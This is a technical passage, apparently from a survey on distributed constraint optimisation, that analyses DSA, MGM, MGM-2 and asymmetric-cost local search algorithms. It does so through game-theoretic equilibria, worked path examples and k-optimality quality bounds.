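The four-agent path gets worse gradually as $p$ rises, so the abrupt change must come from larger networks. A likely cause is feedback, in which a collision creates new clashes, the clashes give more agents a reason to move, and more moving agents cause more collisions. When $p$ is low, agents settle faster than collisions unsettle them and the settled regions grow, but when $p$ is high, collisions keep causing further collisions. For example, if an agent and its ten neighbours each move with probability $p$,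 the chance that only that agent moves is $p(1-p)^{10}$, about 1 in 120 for $p = 0.3$ and about 1 in 11 billion for $p = 0.9$.

In theory, DSA-A always stops eventually for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Whenever some agent can improve, there is a positive chance that it alone moves, which lowers the cost. Because the number of assignments is finite, an unbroken run of such moves must end at a local optimum, and a long enough run will eventually occur. In a thrashing network, though, this can take too long for the guarantee to be useful.

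The critical value depends on the problem. Ridgway and Mailler (2015), in *Dynamic Theoretical Analysis of the Distributed Stochastic and Distributed Breakout Algorithms*, report that most researchers put the best $p$ at about 0.3. Their own experiments suggest a higher value, on random constraint satisfaction problems with 200 agents, three values per agent and a third of all value pairs forbidden on each constraint. In the procedure they print, an agent moves only when it can strictly improve, which corresponds to DSA-A.

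Their analysis looks at one violated constraint at a time. In any round neither of its agents moves with probability $(1-p)^2$, one does with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both do with probability $p^2$. They assume that a lone mover repairs the constraint, and that two simultaneous movers repair it only by luck, with probability $1-t$, where $t$ is the share of forbidden pairs. If $E$ is the number of violated constraints and $B$ the number at which the search levels off, then

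$$\frac{dE}{dt_{\text{round}}} \approx -(E-B)\,\big[\,2p(1-p) + (1-t)\,p^2\,\big]$$

The bracketed term is the share of removable violations that disappears each round. For $t = 0.33$ it peaks near $p = 0.75$, so by this estimate agents should move with a probability well above 0.3 to improve fastest. The table compares the estimate with the measurements for the densest problems, which had about 537 constraints, or 5.4 neighbours per agent. Each row averages 100 problems.

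| $p$ | Estimated share removed per round | Measured share | Violations left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 45.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 44.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 42.2 |

The estimate is too high for low $p$, probably because a lone mover often moves to repair some other constraint. But the search got faster as $p$ rose and ended with slightly fewer violations. It showed no sign of thrashing at $p = 0.7$. These networks were sparse, and agents that never move sideways have fewer chances to collide, so the result does not show that 0.7 is safe for DSA-B or for dense problems. Ridgway and Mailler were interested in problems that change while the agents work, where an algorithm that recovers twice as fast may be more useful than one with a slightly better final answer.

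DSA copes fairly well with a changing problem. Fitzpatrick and Meertens ran their second version with $p = 0.3$ while replacing a fifth of the agents every 30 steps. Conflicts jumped after each replacement and soon fell again. Losing or scrambling half of the messages made the colourings worse but did not make the algorithm collapse. Graphs of 500 and 5,000 agents gave nearly the same results.

### Comparison with breakout

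Zhang and colleagues compared DSA with distributed breakout on colouring and on their scheduling problems. With a well-chosen $p$, DSA's solutions were as good or better, and it used far less communication. They judged each algorithm by the assignment the agents held when the run ended. Zivan and colleagues object that this underrates algorithms that explore, because they may have reached a better assignment earlier and left it.

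Breakout has the advantage over DSA on paths and trees because DSA has no memory of where a conflict has been. On an unweighted path, a conflict on an inner edge moves left or right with equal chance until it moves off one end. If agents move one at a time, a conflict on edge $k$ of a path of $n$ agents takes $k(n-k)$ moves on average to do so. For a conflict in the middle of 100 agents, that is 2,500 moves. Breakout's weights push the conflict in one direction, which is why Zhang and Wittenburg's step counts grew only about as fast as their chains did.

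DSA's lack of memory helps on the eight-agent ring that breakout fails to solve. Under DSA-B, the two conflicts move around the ring independently, and eventually they meet and cancel out.

### Do sideways moves repay their cost?

Agents send messages for every sideways move, but the move does not lower the cost. *Getting What You Pay For* (Smith and Mailler, 2010) tested whether such moves are worthwhile on graph colouring and sensor tracking. It compared DSA with distributed breakout and several other methods, including ones that accept a worse cost, and then reduced or removed the moves each method uses to escape local optima. The algorithms used far fewer resources, and their solutions were not significantly worse.

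The path is consistent with this, even though agents that cannot move sideways stay at (B,W,W,B) forever, because they usually avoid getting stuck. Suppose the four agents start with random colours and move one at a time, each time choosing at random among the agents that can strictly improve. Over the eight possible patterns of clashes, they get stuck with one conflict in about 28% of cases and reach 0 in the rest. Improving moves alone therefore reduce the average cost from 1.5 to 0.28, and sideways moves can remove at most the remaining 0.28.

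Whether that is a small or a large benefit depends on the purpose. In optimisation, a solution with a few conflicts left is still useful, so Smith and Mailler's finding is a good reason to save the messages. In constraint satisfaction, a search that gets stuck has failed, so the 28% of cases in which it gets stuck are all failures that sideways moves would have prevented. Smith and Mailler tested optimisation, so their results don't settle the question for constraint satisfaction.

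DSA-B uses one probability for both kinds of move, so an agent that can remove five conflicts is no more likely to act than one that can only shift a conflict. This seems hard to justify. Zivan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents with more to gain moved with a higher probability. The search converged faster and, where agents reported only changes, they sent far fewer messages, but the solutions were no better. This fits the path example, where a better choice of $p$ shortens the wait but doesn't change where the conflict can go.

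### Strict local optima and general costs

On the path with weights 3, 1 and 3, the assignment (B,W,W,B) is a strict local optimum. Every agent's best reply is its current value, so no variant of DSA makes a move, whatever $p$ is. Collisions don't help either, since they happen only when at least two agents move at once.

Sideways moves need ties, which are rare in DCOPs with general costs. In a randomly coloured two-colour problem with equal weights, an agent with ten neighbours has a tie whenever five of them share its colour, which happens about 25% of the time. If the constraints instead have random whole-number costs from 0 to 99, the chance that two given values tie for that agent is about 0.3%. With real-valued costs it is practically zero, and the three variants become the same algorithm. The colouring experiments are therefore useful for studying plateaus but provide little evidence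 about problems with general costs.

With general costs, DSA can also reach a worse solution because its agents don't compare gains. In the meeting problem, suppose the first agent is at 7:00 and the second at 1:00. Both want to switch, and if only one does, each is equally likely to be the one. If the first switches, they meet at 1:00, at a cost of 0. If the second switches, they meet at 7:00, at a cost of 9, and stay there. So DSA gets stuck at 7:00 half the time, for any $p$ between 0 and 1. Agents that compare gains always avoid this from the same start.

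## Local optima as pure Nash equilibria: the game view from 2004

By 2004, researchers were running breakout and DSA on DCOPs with arbitrary cost tables but had few proofs about how either algorithm behaves on such problems. Pearce and colleagues gave this as their reason for turning to game theory. *Distributed Algorithms for DCOP* (Maheswaran, Pearce and Tambe, 2004) had taken the first step by rewriting a DCOP as a game whose players are the agents.

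### Games and potentials

In a game, each player picks one action from its own list, and the players' actions together determine each player's payoff. An action is a best reply if the player could not get a higher payoff by switching while the others keep their actions. In a pure Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions. "Pure" means that players choose actions outright instead of drawing them at random. The equilibrium is strict if any player who switched alone would get a lower payoff.

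Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ, so in every outcome the loser could have won by showing the other side.

In 1996, Monderer and Shapley described a class of games in which this cannot happen. A game belongs to it if there is a single function $P$ of the joint choice, the potential, that tracks every player's payoff $u_i$ in the following sense. Whenever player $i$ switches from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ and nobody else moves,

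$$P(x_i', x_{-i}) - P(x_i, x_{-i}) = u_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - u_i(x_i, x_{-i})$$

The players' payoffs may be quite different from one another. The condition concerns only how they change when one player moves.

### The game behind a DCOP

A DCOP becomes a game if each agent's actions are its values and agent $i$'s payoff is $-c_i(x)$, where $c_i(x)$ is its local cost. The full cost of each constraint counts towards the local costs of both its agents, so the local costs of all the agents add up to $2F(x)$.

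When one agent moves alone, its local cost and the total cost change by the same amount, because the constraints that don't involve it are unaffected. Therefore $-F$ is a potential for the game. Chapman, Rogers and Jennings stated this as a theorem in *Benchmarking Hybrid Algorithms for Distributed Constraint Optimisation Games* and based their comparison of algorithms on it.

When one agent changes its value, the total cost and that agent's local cost change by the same amount. A single-agent move therefore lowers the total exactly when it lowers the mover's local cost, so the local optima and the pure Nash equilibria are the same assignments. By the same argument, the strict local optima are the strict equilibria.

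Every DCOP game also has at least one pure equilibrium. There are finitely many assignments, so at least one has the lowest total cost, and no single-agent move can improve on it. Every globally optimal assignment is therefore an equilibrium. Pearce and colleagues point out that graphical games in general, in which each player's payoff depends only on its neighbours, need not have a pure equilibrium. Other equilibria of a DCOP game can be much worse than the optimum, like the one in which both assistants choose 7:00.

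The game also has what Monderer and Shapley called the finite improvement property. If players switch one at a time and each gains by its switch, they reach an equilibrium after finitely many switches. The argument is the one given earlier for improving moves in a DCOP, with the potential in place of the total cost. The switches do not have to be best replies.

The agents in a DCOP are not selfish, and the system's designer chooses their payoffs. The designer could give every agent the total cost $F$ instead of its local cost $c_i$. This would not change the agents' incentives or the equilibria, since $F$ and $c_i$ differ only by a term that agent $i$ cannot influence. But each agent would then need to know the whole assignment, which is much more information than the local cost requires.

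Other objectives do not always split so easily. Li and Marden, in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, note that the usual methods for deriving payoffs from a system-wide goal typically guarantee neither local payoffs nor good equilibria. Their design achieves both, under fairly mild conditions on the network, by having agents keep and exchange estimates of everyone's decisions. It requires a smooth convex cost and continuous choices, so it does not apply to a DCOP, where agents choose from finite lists.

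### The equilibria of the four-agent path

The path with weights 3, 1 and 3 has 16 assignments. Swapping black and white everywhere doesn't change any cost, so the table lists the assignments in pairs.

| Assignments | Clashing edges | Total cost | Agents that can gain, with their gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B,W,B,W), (W,B,W,B) | none | 0 | none |
| (B,W,W,B), (W,B,B,W) | middle | 1 | none |
| (B,B,W,B), (W,W,B,W) | first | 3 | 1 gains 3, 2 gains 2 |
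| (B,W,B,B), (W,B,W,W) | last | 3 | 3 gains 2, 4 gains 3 |
| (B,B,B,W), (W,W,W,B) | first, middle | 4 | 1 gains 3, 2 gains 4 |
| (B,W,W,W), (W,B,B,B) | middle, last | 4 | 3 gains 4, 4 gains 3 |
| (B,B,W,W), (W,W,B,B) | first, last | 6 | 1 and 4 gain 3, 2 and 3 gain 2 |
| (B,B,B,B), (W,W,W,W) | all | 7 | 1 and 4 gain 3, 2 and 3 gain 4 |

The four equilibria are in the first two rows. Two of them are optimal and two are not.

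There is a shorter way to find the equilibria. An agent at the end of the path has only one neighbour and can always avoid clashing with it, so at an equilibrium the first and last edges are free of clashes. The middle edge may or may not clash. A path of three agents has no bad equilibrium, since both of its edges are end edges, so four agents are the fewest that can get stuck when two-colouring a path.

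With weights of 1 on every edge, the same four assignments are the equilibria, but (B,W,W,B) and (W,B,B,W) are no longer strict.

### The maximum gain message algorithm

The finite improvement property guarantees convergence when agents move one at a time, which would be slow in a large network. The maximum gain message algorithm (MGM) keeps this guarantee while letting agents that are not neighbours move at the same time. It is distributed breakout without the weights. Neighbours exchange values and then gains, and an agent moves only if it has the largest positive gain in its neighbourhood, with ties settled by a fixed order of agents.

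Every constraint therefore has at most one moving agent, and the changes in cost add up. If $M$ is the set of agents that move and $g_i$ is the gain of agent $i$,

$$F(x^{\text{new}}) = F(x^{\text{old}}) - \sum_{i \in M} g_i$$

As long as any agent can gain by moving, at least one does. No neighbour can beat the agent with the largest gain in the network, or the first such agent in the order if several tie. So the total cost falls in every round until the agents reach an equilibrium, and then it stays the same. Pearce and colleagues proved that the total keeps improving. To show that the process ends, they used a result about Hopfield networks (networks of simple artificial neurons), but the finite number of assignments is enough to prove it.

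The proof needs the rule for ties. In the traffic light game of Pearce and colleagues, two agents each choose red or green. When the game is converted to costs, the cost is 1 if both choose red, 0 if exactly one chooses green, and 1,001 if both choose green. If both start at red, each has a gain of 1. If an agent could move only when its gain was strictly larger than its neighbour's, neither would ever move, and they would stay at an assignment that is not an equilibrium. When the order of the agents breaks the tie, the first agent turns green and the cost falls to 0.

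On the four-agent path, MGM reaches a cost of 0 from every row of the table except the second, where the agents are already stuck. From a random start it therefore fails in 2 cases out of 16, or 12.5%. Agents that take improving moves in random order do worse, getting stuck in half of all cases. Sometimes agent 1 or agent 4 repairs an end edge when its inner neighbour could have repaired two edges at once, and sometimes an inner agent shifts a clash from an end edge to the middle edge, where it stays.

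MGM does less well against DSA on larger problems. Pearce and colleagues compared the two on ten networks of 40 agents, with three values per agent and 120 constraints, using 100 random starts on each network. Their DSA agents moved only when they could strictly improve. On graph colouring, DSA overtook MGM with both $p = 0.5$ and, later, $p = 0.9$. With random rewards from 1 to 10, DSA with $p = 0.9$ was ahead throughout. Part of the reason is that an MGM round takes two message exchanges and a DSA round takes one. Another possible reason is that collisions between neighbours sometimes divert DSA before it settles into a poor equilibrium.

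MGM did best in the third comparison, in which two neighbours that choose the same value incur a penalty of 1,000, unless both choose a designated safe value. Choosing different values earns between 10 and 100. Almost every agent has a reason to change its value in the first rounds, so under DSA many neighbours changed at the same time, collided and pushed the total below zero for several rounds. MGM never made the total worse. Pearce and colleagues argue that this guarantee matters more than a better average for aircraft or rovers that may lose contact at any moment and have to act on their current assignment.

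### When neighbours move together

It is possible to work out exactly how far simultaneous moves depart from the potential argument. Suppose neighbours $i$ and $j$ both move in the same round, and let $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$ be the changes in cost that each would have caused by moving alone. Then the total changes by

$$\Delta_i + \Delta_j + \big[ f_{ij}(x_i', x_j') - f_{ij}(x_i', x_j) - f_{ij}(x_i, x_j') + f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) \big]$$

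The term in brackets depends only on the constraint the two agents share. In the traffic light game, when both agents start at red, each expects a change of −1. The bracket is 1,001 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1,002, so the total rises by 1,002 − 2 = 1,000.

When several agents move, each pair of moving neighbours adds a bracket of this kind. MGM avoids these brackets altogether, while DSA only makes them less likely.

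The equilibria do not depend on how agents take turns, so DSA can still end at one. *A unifying framework for iterative approximate best–response algorithms for distributed constraint optimisation*, by Chapman, Rogers and colleagues, uses this to carry proofs over from game theory. It breaks an algorithm down into how an agent scores its values, how it picks one, and which agents may move in a round. Their proof that DSA-A eventually reaches an equilibrium uses the argument from the previous section, that a long enough run of improving moves by one agent at a time will occur sooner or later.

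Chapman and colleagues claim that DSA-B is certain to reach a strict equilibrium eventually if the game has one, but ties can make this false. The five-agent path with edge weights 3, 1, 1 and 3 is a counterexample. Its optimal colourings are strict equilibria, but from (B,W,W,B,W) DSA-B only ever moves the clash between the two middle edges. They argue by following improving moves to an equilibrium, but overlook that this equilibrium may not be strict. If no agent ever faces a tie, every equilibrium is strict and the claim holds.

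Because the agents exchange values over many rounds, they could be seen as playing a repeated game. In such a game, players can sustain outcomes that are not equilibria of a single round by threatening to punish each other later. Chapman and colleagues rule this out by treating the rounds as negotiation before the agents act once. They suggest that one could instead assume that agents consider only their next payoff, as DSA and MGM agents do anyway.

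### Agents with several variables

Pearce and colleagues assume that each agent has one variable. If an agent has several, its payoff is still minus the cost of the constraints it takes part in, and $-F$ is still a potential. But its action is a choice of values for all its variables, so at an equilibrium no agent can gain by changing any combination of them, which is a stronger condition than optimality under changes to one variable.

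In the path with weights 3, 1 and 3, only the two optimal equilibria remain if one agent controls variables 1 and 2 and another controls variables 3 and 4. At (B,W,W,B), no change to a single variable lowers the cost, but the first agent can switch both of its variables to reach (W,B,W,B), which has a cost of 0.

The result depends on which agent owns which variables. Suppose one agent has variables 1 and 3 and the other has 2 and 4. At (B,W,W,B), the first agent could switch variable 1, variable 3 or both, and the cost would rise to 4, 3 or 6. The second agent faces the same three costs. All four equilibria remain, because neither agent owns two variables that need to change together. Even an agent that owns the right variables has 59,049 combinations to consider if it has ten variables with three values each.

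The correspondence also requires the total reward to be a sum. Chapman and colleagues describe including hard constraints, which the agents must satisfy, by multiplying the total reward by zero if any of them is violated. If an assignment violates two hard constraints that share no agent, no single agent can repair both. Any one agent's move then leaves the total reward at zero, so the assignment is a local optimum, however low its other rewards are.

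### When the two agents pay different costs

So far, both agents on a constraint have paid the same cost. The equivalence can fail if they do not. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, and each cell of the table gives the first agent's cost followed by the second's:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 1, 1 (total 2) | 3, 0 (total 3) |
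| **First agent defects** | 0, 3 (total 3) | 2, 2 (total 4) |

An agent lowers its own cost by 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it has the highest total cost in the table. It is not a local optimum of the total, because if one agent cooperated instead, its own cost would rise from 2 to 3 but the other's would fall from 2 to 0, reducing the total from 4 to 3. Mutual cooperation is the global optimum, but either agent could lower its own cost by defecting.

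This game does have a potential, the number of cooperating agents. Each switch from cooperating to defecting lowers both the mover's cost and this number by 1. The total cost is 4 minus this number, so each switch raises the total by 1. Agents that only reduce their own costs are certain to stop, and they stop at the assignment with the highest total cost.

The same thing happens on a network. Chapman and colleagues prove that if the game on each constraint has a potential, their sum is a potential for the whole game. If every constraint is a prisoner's dilemma, local search therefore converges to every agent defecting, with a total of 4 per constraint where 2 was possible.

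Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies has no potential. If the loser's cost is 1 and the winner's is 0, the total is always 1, so all four assignments are global optima, but none is an equilibrium. When the players switch in turn until they are back where they started, a potential would return to its starting value, so the movers' changes in cost would have to sum to zero. In matching pennies, the loser makes each of the four switches and lowers their own cost by 1, so the changes sum to −4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the changes are −1, −1, +1 and +1, which sum to zero.

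An ordinary DCOP can acquire unequal costs during the search if neighbours keep separate breakout penalties for the constraint they share.

### Asymmetric DCOPs

Unequal costs are common in practice. People attending the same meeting value its time differently, and a rise in the price of electricity at busy hours costs heavy users more than light ones. Grubshtein, Zivan and colleagues (2010), in *Local search for Distributed Asymmetric Optimization*, therefore defined the asymmetric DCOP, in which a constraint gives each of its agents a cost of its own. The agents still cooperate, and the goal is still the lowest total over all of them. Their example has two agents, with values $a$ and $b$ for the first and $x$ and $y$ for the second:

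| | Second agent: $x$ | Second agent: $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent: $a$** | 3, 4 (total 7) | 6, 1 (total 7) |
| **First agent: $b$** | 7, 2 (total 9) | 5, 8 (total 13) |

MGM never converges here if each agent counts only its own costs. From $(a,x)$ the second agent gains 3 by switching to $y$. The first then gains 1 by switching to $b$, which raises the total cost from 7 to 13. The second gains 6 by going back to $x$, the first gains 4 by going back to $a$, and the cycle starts again. The total cost repeats the sequence 7, 7, 13, 9 for as long as the algorithm runs.

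One solution is for the agents to tell each other their costs and use the sum as an ordinary shared cost. The table then holds 7, 7, 9 and 13, and the results about potentials apply again. From $(b,y)$ the first agent gains 6 and the second gains 4, so MGM moves to $(a,y)$ in one step and stops. But agents may have good reasons to keep their costs private.

Another idea is to keep a symmetric constraint and add a cost for each agent that depends only on its own value. Grinshpoun, Grubshtein and colleagues (2014), in *Asymmetric Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, use the same table to prove that this cannot represent every case. The added costs alone would have to account for the difference between the two agents' costs in every cell, which is −1 at $(a,x)$, −3 at $(b,y)$, and 5 at each of the other two. If each difference were a term for the first agent's value minus a term for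 the second's, the two diagonals would have the same sum, but they add up to −4 and 10.

A third approach, from earlier work on scheduling, gives each agent a copy of its neighbour's variable, so that the agent can express its own costs as constraints between variables it owns. A heavy penalty, 50 in the example, forces each copy to agree with its original. The result is a correct symmetric DCOP that complete algorithms can solve, but local search gets stuck on it. Once all the copies agree, an agent that changes its own variable or its copy breaks an agreement and adds 50 to the cost. Every consistent assignment is therefore a local optimum and an equilibrium, including $(b,y)$ at a cost of 13. This version has four pure equilibria, whereas the original game had none. In effect, the agents stop at the first consistent assignment they find.

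### Local search with shared costs

Grubshtein and colleagues proposed three algorithms in which agents reveal some of their costs as they go.

In asymmetric coordinated local search (ACLS), an agent proposes to its neighbours a value that would lower its own cost, favouring larger gains. They reply with what the change would cost them. The agent adds up the replies, scaled by a constant that sets how much it cooperates, and if the result is better than the current state, it makes the move with probability $p$. In the prisoner's dilemma, this stops an agent from defecting when the other would lose more than the defector gains. It does not get the agents out of mutual defection, because cooperating would raise an agent's own cost, so neither agent proposes it.

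In minimal constraint sharing MGM (MCS-MGM), after a neighbour moves, an agent checks how much its own cost on their constraint has risen. If the rise is larger than the gain the neighbour had announced, the agent passes its cost for that combination of values to the neighbour and counts zero for it from then on. The third algorithm, guaranteed convergence asymmetric MGM (GCA-MGM), does the same after any rise.

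Passing costs on works well in the two-agent example. Under MCS-MGM, the agents start at $(b,y)$ and go once around the cycle. When the first agent switches to $b$ for a gain of 1, the second agent's cost rises by 7, so the second passes its cost of 8 on to the first. The first agent's cost at $(b,y)$ is now 13, and it returns to $a$. Neither agent can then gain by switching from $(a,y)$, which has the optimal total cost of 7.

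GCA-MGM does worse from the same start. The second agent switches to $x$, which raises the first agent's cost from 5 to 7, and the first agent passes all 7 on to the second. The second agent's cost is now 9 at $(b,x)$ and would be 8 at $(b,y)$, so it switches back. This raises the first agent's cost from 0 to 5, which it also passes on. The second agent's cost is now 13 at $(b,y)$, so it returns to $x$. The agents stop there, with a total cost of 9. The first agent could lower the total to 7 by switching to $a$, but its own cost is already 0, so it stays at $b$.

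This contradicts a theorem in both papers, that GCA-MGM always converges to a local optimum of the total cost. In the proof, each harmful move triggers a transfer of costs and the same move cannot do harm again, so harmful moves must eventually run out. This is a reason to expect the agents to stop moving, but they need not stop at a local optimum, because an agent that has passed its costs to a neighbour no longer takes them into account. Giving both agents the sum of the constraint's two sides avoids this, since each agent then accounts for the full effect of its own moves.

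MCS-MGM was the best of the three in experiments. Grubshtein and colleagues ran problems with 100 agents, each with ten values and about ten neighbours. In the first set, every forbidden combination cost an agent 1, and in the second, costs ranged from 0 to 9. The sets were small, with five networks in the first and ten in the second. The table gives the average total cost after 1,000 rounds and the share of private cost information that the agents revealed.

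| Algorithm | Cost, first set | Revealed | Cost, second set | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCS-MGM | 42.2 | 0.24% | 1,198.4 | 1.28% |
| GCA-MGM | 52.2 | 0.32% | 1,355.5 | 1.58% |
| ACLS | 56.6 | 57.25% | 1,217.6 | 5.82% |

Ordinary MGM reached 61.4 on the first set. MGM-2, which lets pairs of agents change together, reached 67 and revealed 82% of the information. Larger groups do not solve the problem, because a pair that looks only at its own costs can harm its neighbours just as a single agent can. ACLS revealed far less on the second set because its agents settled sooner there and then stopped making proposals.

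Grinshpoun and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 200 agents and 500 problems of each of three kinds, and MCS-MGM again did best on all three. DSA did worse than MGM, the reverse of the usual result on symmetric problems. They call this surprising but do not explain it. One possible explanation is that when costs are unequal, a move can do harm even without a collision, and DSA agents do more harm because they move more often.

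These algorithms all aim for the lowest total cost. If the agents are selfish, a low total is of little use when some agent would abandon it, so the goal becomes finding an equilibrium. Litov and Meisels (2016), in *Distributed Search for Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, write such a game as an asymmetric DCOP and search it completely. Agents choose values in a fixed order, and after each choice the earlier neighbours check whether their own values could still be best replies. To do this, each agent works out the lowest and highest cost that each of its values could end up with. If the highest cost of another value is below the lowest cost of the current one, the current value cannot be part of an equilibrium, and the search backtracks.

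They tested this on random networks of 10 to 20 agents and report that revealing at most 7% of the private information gave a tenfold speedup. A complete search can also establish that there is no pure equilibrium, which MGM cannot do. On matching pennies or the table of Grubshtein and colleagues, MGM agents would keep moving.

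## How many local optima, how bad, how slow to reach, and what group moves change

A DCOP can have many local optima, but agents can escape some of them by changing their values in groups. *How Local Is That Optimum?*, by Pearce, Maheswaran and Tambe, introduced $k$-optimality as a scale for local optima. An assignment is $k$-optimal if no group of $k$ or fewer agents can lower the total cost by changing together.

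An ordinary local optimum is 1-optimal. Every $(k+1)$-optimal assignment is also $k$-optimal, so the set of $k$-optimal assignments can only shrink as $k$ grows. With $n$ agents, only the global optima are $n$-optimal. Meeting at 7:00 is 1-optimal but not 2-optimal. The same is true of (B,W,W,B) on the four-agent path with weights 3, 1 and 3, because agents 1 and 2 can switch together and reach a cost of 0.

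A search for improving group moves only needs to check connected groups. If a group splits into two parts with no constraint between them, its change in cost is the sum of the changes in the two parts, so if the whole group can gain, at least one part can gain by itself. For $k = 2$ it is therefore enough to check pairs of neighbours.

### How many there can be

Suppose each group of $k$ agents has exactly one best combination of values, whatever values the other agents take. Two different $k$-optimal assignments must then differ in the values of more than $k$ agents. Otherwise, some group of $k$ agents would have two best combinations for the same values of the other agents.

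Designers of error-correcting codes face the same counting problem. They want as many code words as possible, but any two must differ in a minimum number of letters so that the receiver can repair errors. Pearce and colleagues applied the known limits on the size of codes to $k$-optimal assignments. The simplest limit for $n$ agents with $q$ values each is $q^{n-k}$, because two different $k$-optimal assignments cannot give the first $n-k$ agents all the same values.

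For the four-agent path, this bound gives at most $2^3 = 8$ local optima, and the path has 4. The bound is loose because it holds for any network of four agents.

For $k = 2$ the same formula gives 4, but at most two assignments can be 2-optimal. If there were three, any two would differ in at least three agents, so the three pairs would have at least nine differences in total. Each agent has only two colours, so at least two of the three assignments give it the same colour, and it adds at most two differences. The four agents therefore add at most eight, which is a contradiction. The path has exactly two 2-optimal assignments, the two alternating colourings.

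On larger problems, the upper limits on the number of local optima are huge. With 40 agents and three values each, there are about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ assignments, and the bound allows up to a third of them to be local optima. For $k = 2$, each 2-optimal assignment has 80 others one change away and shares none of them with another 2-optimal assignment. It therefore takes up 81 assignments, so there can be at most about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ 2-optimal assignments. Pearce and colleagues suggest comparing such limits before deciding whether larger groups are worth the extra messages, but these limits don't show how often a search ends at a local optimum or how good that optimum is.

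The limits also depend on the assumption about ties. If all the entries in every table are equal, every assignment is optimal, so no limit below $q^n$ can hold. The limits are therefore not guaranteed for colouring with equal weights, where ties are common.

Pearce and colleagues examined quality directly by listing every assignment of small problems with 12 agents, three values and 36 constraints. The 2-optimal assignments were better on average than the 1-optimal ones, both for colouring and for random rewards. Pearce and colleagues caution that a search may not reach all of these assignments equally often.

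### How bad they can be

A local optimum can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose two agents earn 1 if both choose $a$, $M$ if both choose $b$, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing $a$ is a strict equilibrium, since either agent would lose 1 by switching alone. It earns $1/M$ of the optimum, and $M$ can be any large number.

For larger groups there is a guarantee. Pearce and Tambe (2007), in *Quality Guarantees on k-Optimal Solutions for Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, state it for rewards, all of them non-negative. Costs would not work here, because the optimum can cost 0 and then no multiple of it limits anything. Let $R(x)$ be the total reward, $a$ a $k$-optimal assignment and $a^*$ a global optimum. If every constraint links two agents and $2 \le k < n$, then

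$$R(a) \ \ge\ \frac{k-1}{2n-k-1}\, R(a^*)$$

The proof is a count. In the worst case $a$ and $a^*$ differ in every agent. Pick any $k$ agents and switch them to their values in $a^*$. Since $a$ is $k$-optimal, the result earns at most $R(a)$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick the group. A given constraint has both its agents in the group $\binom{n-2}{k-2}$ times, and then earns what it earns in $a^*$. It has neither agent in the group $\binom{n-2}{k}$ times, and then earns what it earns in $a$. In the remaining cases it earns at least 0. Adding everything up,

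$$\binom{n}{k} R(a) \ \ge\ \binom{n-2}{k-2} R(a^*) + \binom{n-2}{k} R(a)$$

and solving for $R(a)$ gives the guarantee. For $k = 1$ no group contains both agents of a constraint, so the first term disappears and the argument yields nothing, as the two-agent example requires.

The guarantee weakens as the number of agents grows, unless the network has a simple shape. On a ring, where only groups of adjacent agents matter, the same counting argument gives a guarantee of $(k-1)/(k+1)$ for any length. This also covers paths, since a path is a ring with one constraint whose reward is always zero.

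| $k$ | Any network, 10 agents | Any network, 40 agents | Ring or path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 1.3% | 33% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 5.4% | 67% |

The general guarantee is the best possible without knowing more about the network. Suppose five agents are all linked to each other, and each constraint gives a reward of 1 if both its agents choose 1, 1/3 if both choose 0, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is 10/3 if all agents choose 0 and 10 if all choose 1. If three agents switch from 0 to 1, the constraints among them give 3 and the constraint between the other two still gives 1/3, so the total stays at 10/3. If only one or two switch, the total falls. All zeros is therefore 3-optimal, and its total is exactly the guaranteed third of the optimum. If four agents switched together, the total would rise to 6.

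The guarantee can be very weak when converted back into costs. For example, suppose 40 agents share 120 constraints with costs spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each cost is turned into a reward by subtracting it from 100. Even if the optimum costs 0, the theorem only ensures that a 2-optimal assignment costs at most about 11,844 out of a possible 12,000, while a random assignment costs about 6,000. The theorem also requires finite costs, so it does not cover hard constraints. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues later derived better bounds for problems with hard constraints or a known range of rewards in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*.

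Pearce and Tambe give a second kind of guarantee, the share of all assignments that a $k$-optimal one must equal or beat. For five agents with two values each and $k = 3$, it is 26 of 32, or 29 of 32 if the agents form a path. This guarantee is of little use on large problems. With 40 agents and three values each, a 2-optimal assignment is guaranteed to equal or beat only 3,201 assignments, including itself, out of $1.2 \times 10^{19}$.

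### Moving in pairs

MGM, in which an agent moves only if it has the largest gain in its neighbourhood, stops at any 1-optimal assignment. Its extension MGM-2 stops only at 2-optimal ones. A round takes five exchanges of messages:

1. The agents exchange values.
2. Each agent becomes an offerer with probability $q$. An offerer picks one neighbour at random and sends it the joint moves the two could make.
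3. An agent that made no offer compares the best offer it received with the best move it could make alone. If the offer gains more, it accepts and the two become partners. It declines all the others.
4. Every agent sends its gain to its neighbours. Partners send the gain of their joint move, in which the constraint between them counts once.
5. Partners tell each other whether their joint gain beats the gains of their other neighbours, and they move only if it does on both sides. Agents without a partner follow the MGM rule.

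Neighbours move in the same round only if they are partners, so the total cost never rises. SCA-2, the stochastic version, also forms pairs by offers but does not compare gains. Partners always make their joint move, and the other agents make improving moves with probability $p$, as in DSA.

On the path at (B,W,W,B), agents 1 and 2 can gain 1 by switching together, and so can agents 3 and 4. Agents 2 and 3 have no joint move that lowers the cost, so an offer between them changes nothing. With $q = 0.5$, agents 1 and 2 become partners in three rounds out of eight, and so do agents 3 and 4. Exactly one of these pairs forms in 47% of rounds, and the path then has no conflicts after one joint move.

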